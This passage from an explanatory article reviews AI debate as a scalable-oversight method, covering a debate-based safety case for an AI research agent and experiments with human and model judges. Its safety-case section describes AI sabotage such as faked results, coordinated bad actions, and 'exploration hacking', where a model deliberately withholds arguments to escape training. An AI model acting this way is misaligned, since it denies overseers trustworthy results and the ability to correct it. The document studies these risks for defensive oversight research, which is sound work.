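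It is hard to say what ε is a fraction of. It could be a fraction of the questions that people normally answer, but even if people get 99% of those right, trained debaters might steer every dispute into the other 1%. The rule would also give Bob too much power. Judgements about caffeine studies make up far less than 1% of the questions people answer, so he could overrule all of them and defeat any argument about caffeine. A commenter raised the same problem using questions about whether computer programs ever stop.

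Alternatively, ε could be people's error rate on the questions that trained debaters ask them. Developers can see these questions, and Bob could no longer overrule every answer that matters. But the questions may be so strange that nobody knows how often people get them right.

Bob's rule would also be too long to write down, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. The verifier can ask Cliff whether he would overrule a particular answer, then restore him to the saved state. It can ask about random questions to check that he doesn't overrule too many answers. Cliff would have to work out beforehand which answers will matter, and Irving concedes this could be very hard.

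Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the correct answers. The reply was that teams of experts with more time could check some answers. Failing that, developers could raise ε until debate stopped being useful, then lower it slightly. This fallback would show how much error the method can tolerate without measuring how much people actually make.

### A safety case based on debate

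A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

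The argument rests on four claims:

| Claim | What theory contributes | What else it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training has taught the model to play the debate game almost as well as possible | Proof that good strategies exist within realistic limits | Evidence that training finds them and that the model holds nothing back |
| A model that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers | Proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as a far slower process | Evidence that the slower process finds the truth, even with small errors |
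| The error rate stays low while the agent is in use | Bounds on total losses under continued training, if the reward is accurate | Frequent retraining that works as planned |
| So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm | A calculation of how many errors to expect | Secure computers and an analysis of how sabotage could happen |

The debate theorems mainly support the second claim. The slower process would explore every argument and counterargument and ask people to judge every branch. Prover-estimator debate is meant to reproduce its answers efficiently, but the theorem doesn't show that those answers are true. People may share a bias, or a debater may use a word in different senses in different branches, like "the iceberg" in the physics puzzle. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts. For debates judged by models, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward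 Stronger Models* (2026) suggests testing beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and whether the judge checks the critic's objections.

Proving that good strategies exist is not enough to establish the first claim. The DeepMind team has since found some evidence that debate training can stabilize. When they matched earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob, the results became fairly stable after about 40% of training, with no clear sign that the players were cycling through the same strategies. But players can settle on strategies that are far from the best possible.

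They might even do so deliberately. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model could keep an argument from people by never using it. This is called *exploration hacking*. Suppose both debaters could raise a devastating objection to the caffeine review but never do. Their rewards level off, and the developers conclude that training is complete.

Buhl and colleagues propose several ways to detect this but don't yet know how to rule it out. One is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that Bob wasn't holding back better replies. However, if Bob withheld the objection before, he could keep withholding it. The DeepMind team found that training overcame written instructions to give wrong answers, but they call this a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to mislead might behave differently.

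The last two claims depend on the setting. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in each run and would need 50 bad ones to sabotage a project. At an error rate of 0.1%, each run has about 10 bad actions, which seems safe. But an average of 0.1% over 1,000 runs would also allow a single run to contain 10,000 bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume that the errors could form a coordinated plan, so the average isn't enough. They rely on continued training to keep the rate low within each run, and on the resets to stop errors from building up across runs.

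They concluded in May 2025 that the argument wasn't strong with the techniques available. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more broadly. In industries with long experience of safety-critical systems, engineers use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have tended to write one to justify a finished system.

If one bad action can cause a disaster, the last two claims fail, because retraining comes too late. For such settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating several candidate actions before the agent takes one. They don't expect this to be a complete solution.

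## What happens when people and models judge explanations and debates?

In the theorems, the verifier carries out every check correctly, but a person, or a model standing in for one, may misread a step or believe a confident answer. The proof model in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for this with two error rates, which are how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Most experiments can't separate the two, because they record only whether the judge's verdict was right.

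### One explanation

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check the AI's answer. In one kind of example, a model says that a maze has a way through and draws the route. The user can trace the line in seconds instead of solving the maze herself or taking the model's word. Fok and Weld compare this route to a certificate for an NP-complete problem. In another kind of example, a model calls a film review positive and highlights a sentence that praises the special effects. The user still has to read the whole review, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

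They are interested in cases where a person and a model together do better than either alone, which can happen even when the model is much less accurate than the person. In one of their examples, a person labels 80% of images correctly and the model only 10%. If the model's explanations let her recognise every correct label, she can accept those and label the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

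Fok and Weld list user studies of 29 decision tasks. By their classification, the explanations allowed checking in only five, including a maze task and a trivia quiz. In all five, the person and model together did better than either alone. In the other 24 tasks, this happened only three times, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Most of the 24 tasks used charts or highlights of important features, which describe how a model reached its answer but rarely let anyone check whether that answer is right. The list is not an independent test of Fok and Weld's theory, because they devised the theory to explain these results and decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking.

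They also predict that, if a maze has three exits and the user wants the nearest one, drawing the route to the recommended exit won't help much, but drawing the shortest route to each exit will. Three routes would still not be a sound certificate, because a dishonest model could draw a roundabout route to the nearest exit, and a user who compared the lengths would not notice. Fok and Weld point out that the simpler maze task also has a limit, since a blocked route doesn't show that no open route exists.

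In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers about documents. Relevant passages or a written explanation made them faster without making them less accurate overall. But when an answer was a list or a summary, they were somewhat less accurate with either aid than with the full document, and they relied more on answers that came with an explanation. In a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not make people rely too heavily on the model. Participants often used the evidence provided to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

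Without such evidence, people do worse. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. It also cites attempts to make people more cautious, which reduced misplaced trust without helping them tell good answers from bad ones.

### Two opposed explanations

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared one-sided and two-sided explanations on questions the participants could not check. Each participant had finished high school and judged eight answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each kind of explanation was shown to 25 people. The third column follows from the other figures.

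| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Showing people an argument for the answer led them to accept more right answers but also more wrong ones. Showing them the full reasoning had a similar effect. When people saw arguments on both sides, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People who doubted they could solve a problem themselves, and so most resemble a weak verifier, benefited most from seeing both sides.

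The differences are small, though. With about 200 judgements in each row, chance could easily produce a five-point gap between two rows. A single model also wrote both arguments, with no opponent trying to win and no rebuttals, so the study tests a balanced briefing rather than a debate.

### Questions to a single expert

In *consultancy*, a judge questions one expert who may be defending a wrong answer. Experimenters usually assign the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the expert scores 50%.

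*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. For example, judges had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. The expert was Claude Opus 4.5. The judges' accuracy was 51.3% before consultancy and 48.8% afterwards, so consultancy did not help them on average. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and consultancy lowered their accuracy by 1.3 points.

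*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often. In a talk about this work, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael of New York University cautions that the model acting as judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, a judge who believes it at that rate whether or not it is right scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, so the judge's gullibility was part of the problem. But in a later experiment with a better-calibrated judge, debate was still the only method in which stronger experts made the judge significantly more accurate.

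People can benefit from questioning a model that isn't trying to mislead them. In two of the five successes on Fok and Weld's list, people questioned a model about multiple-choice problems. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that in Michael's consultancies, where both the consultant and the judge were people, many judges went wrong because the consultant hid the relevant evidence.

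These results don't contradict IP = PSPACE. The judges in consultancy asked their own questions in ordinary language and, unlike the verifier in a sum-check, could not compute a final value to compare with the expert's answers.

### Debates judged by people

Carro and colleagues gave other participants a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which made three speeches of up to 100 words each. These judges lacked expertise rather than access to a text. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards.

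This is the clearest recent result in favour of debate with human judges, but the two groups started with different scores, and people who changed their minds at random would also have moved from 41% towards 50%. The final scores after debate and consultancy differ by nine points. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, a nine-point gap could easily be chance.

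Combining judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the verdicts and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy. Confident judges were also right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of verdicts were right after the debate, compared with 75% among the 28% of judges who were at least 85% confident.

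Debate also did better than consultancy on the COVID-19 claims, where it raised accuracy by 6.9 points. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics. People reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

The detective debates of Liu and colleagues, in which manipulative speeches moved people's verdicts, give more reason for caution. The judges never saw the story and relied on the debaters' accounts of it. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. That gap may partly reflect differences between the stories rather than speaking order, because there were only four stories, and the side accusing the real culprit spoke first in every version of two and second in every version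 of the other two.

Only 30% of the judges correctly identified which side had used a manipulative style. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the others were right 46% of the time. This fits Fok and Weld's view that judges do better when they have something to check, although careful judges may have been more likely to look for physical evidence.

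None of these studies tests the debate theorems. The judges lacked knowledge or could not see the story, and the debaters gave speeches on the whole question instead of narrowing their disagreement to one claim the judge could check.

### Debates judged by models

Some experiments with model judges come closer to the theory because the judge can see the whole problem but is worse at solving it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. The stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, the stronger model also played a critic who could agree or disagree with the solution.

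They measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by always giving the same verdict. They also examined a sample of the correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge's own checking, without and with a critic |
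| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points | 67% and 53% |

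In the first three pairs, the critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pair fell to 7.3 points but was still clear. In the last two pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge often repeated the critic's opinion instead of checking it. All the improvement came from the critic's first statement rather than from later rebuttals.

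In the pairs where debate helped, the judge did about as well as the critic, but the critic chose its own side and wasn't rewarded for misleading the judge. A weak judge can apparently adopt a better critic's opinion. The theorems, however, guarantee protection when one side is lying, which this experiment didn't test.

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, examines what happens when both sides try to win. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model scored every combination. The researchers selected the solutions and critiques that scored best for each side instead of training the models.

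Without a critic, the programming solutions that the judge found most convincing were less often correct. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. However, choosing the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference, perhaps because the problems were too easy. In the theorems, by contrast, soundness depends on the opponent finding the winning reply.

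Carro and colleagues also tried several models as judges of their debates. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model and one of the weakest judges, did worst, falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models had little to gain because they already knew most of the answers.

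Another problem with panels of identical models was that a judge whose belief differed from the others' was more likely to give up the right answer than to adopt it. Carro and colleagues gave each panel member either a true or a false general belief about the subject and let the panel discuss the debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges that alone held the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% of the time that judges that alone held the false belief adopted it. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

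### The experiments of 2018 to 2024

Irving and his co-authors included a small experiment in their 2018 proposal for debate. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two debaters who could see the whole image chose them. According to Elasky and his co-authors, the revealed pixels made the judge more accurate. Guan and colleagues later adapted the task for their rewinding experiment.

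Much of the later work used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Kenton and colleagues summarise the early results in their 2026 paper on debate training. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one- or two-turn debates written by people did not significantly help human judges. In 2023 Michael and colleagues hid the passage from the judges and let the debaters quote from it. In this setup, debate helped the judges when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

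In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo argue about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Debate helped people and weaker models find the right answer, and people were better judges than models in every format. The debates helped judges more when the researchers selected the debaters' most persuasive arguments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win such debates, which made model judges more accurate. Training models to persuade judges without an opponent didn't have this benefit.

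When the judge can't see the passage, a debater can help by quoting the right sentence. These experiments therefore mostly test whether debate brings out missing information, whereas the verifier in the theorems has the whole question from the start and lacks only the time or ability to work through it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as judges and included tasks where nothing was hidden. In its experiments, debate beat letting the judge answer alone when there was a hidden text, but the results were mixed otherwise. When the expert chose which answer to defend, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

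### What a faithful test would need

Testing the theorems requires a judge with limited time or ability, debaters who follow the rules used in the proofs, and a question whose answer takes a long argument to justify. Experiments so far have only partly met these conditions.

| Experiment | What the judge lacked | How the debaters argued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image game of 2018 | Most of the image | By revealing pixels |
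| Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | The text | In free speeches |
| Liu and colleagues | The story | In speeches with set stages |
| Carro and colleagues | Expert knowledge | In three short speeches each |
| Elasky and colleagues; Arcadia Alignment | Skill at the task | With a solution and free criticism |
| Guan and Hou | Nothing important | By splitting claims into sub-claims |

Guan and Hou came closest to running a proved protocol. They trained small language models to play prover-estimator debate on questions from QuALITY, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 judged the final sub-claims. These judges were much stronger than the debaters, while the theory is about judges that are much weaker.

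The training failed. Sub-claims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Using models with three or eight billion parameters instead of one billion didn't solve the problem. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theorem and what training rewards. Their experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation, that the models were too weak to split a claim sensibly. They also kept the debates shallow, so the experiment didn't test the long arguments in which obfuscation matters.

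A better test might use a task like the caffeine review, which requires 5,000 judgements. A team of experts would first work through the whole review, so the experimenters would know what careful people conclude. The judge could look at any study but would have time to assess only a few.

The debaters would then follow a protocol such as the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, and the judge would rule only on the last sub-claim, without reading speeches about caffeine in general. The experimenters would reward dishonest debaters for winning and give them obfuscated arguments to use. They would separately report how often false claims won against an honest Bob and how often true claims lost against a dishonest Bob, since a single accuracy figure would combine soundness and completeness.

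For comparison, other judges could spend the same time reading the studies alone, checking random entries or listening to a free debate. The experimenters should also vary the length of the argument, because the theorem makes an unusual prediction about its effect. If each claim splits into 99 parts and the sensitivity is 4, adding a level makes the full argument 99 times as long, but the judge should need only about four times as many rulings to be equally reliable.

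Human error could spoil even this test. In the earlier three-level example, one run of the debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64, so about 300 runs are enough if the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge instead errs independently on 5% of the final sub-claims, an honest Alice appears to fail in 5% of runs and a well-hidden liar in about 6.4%. Telling them apart with 99% reliability would take nearly 6,000 runs, and the experimenters would have to know the judge's error rate precisely. Guan and Hou now recommend making sure verdicts on the smallest claims are reliable before training any debaters.
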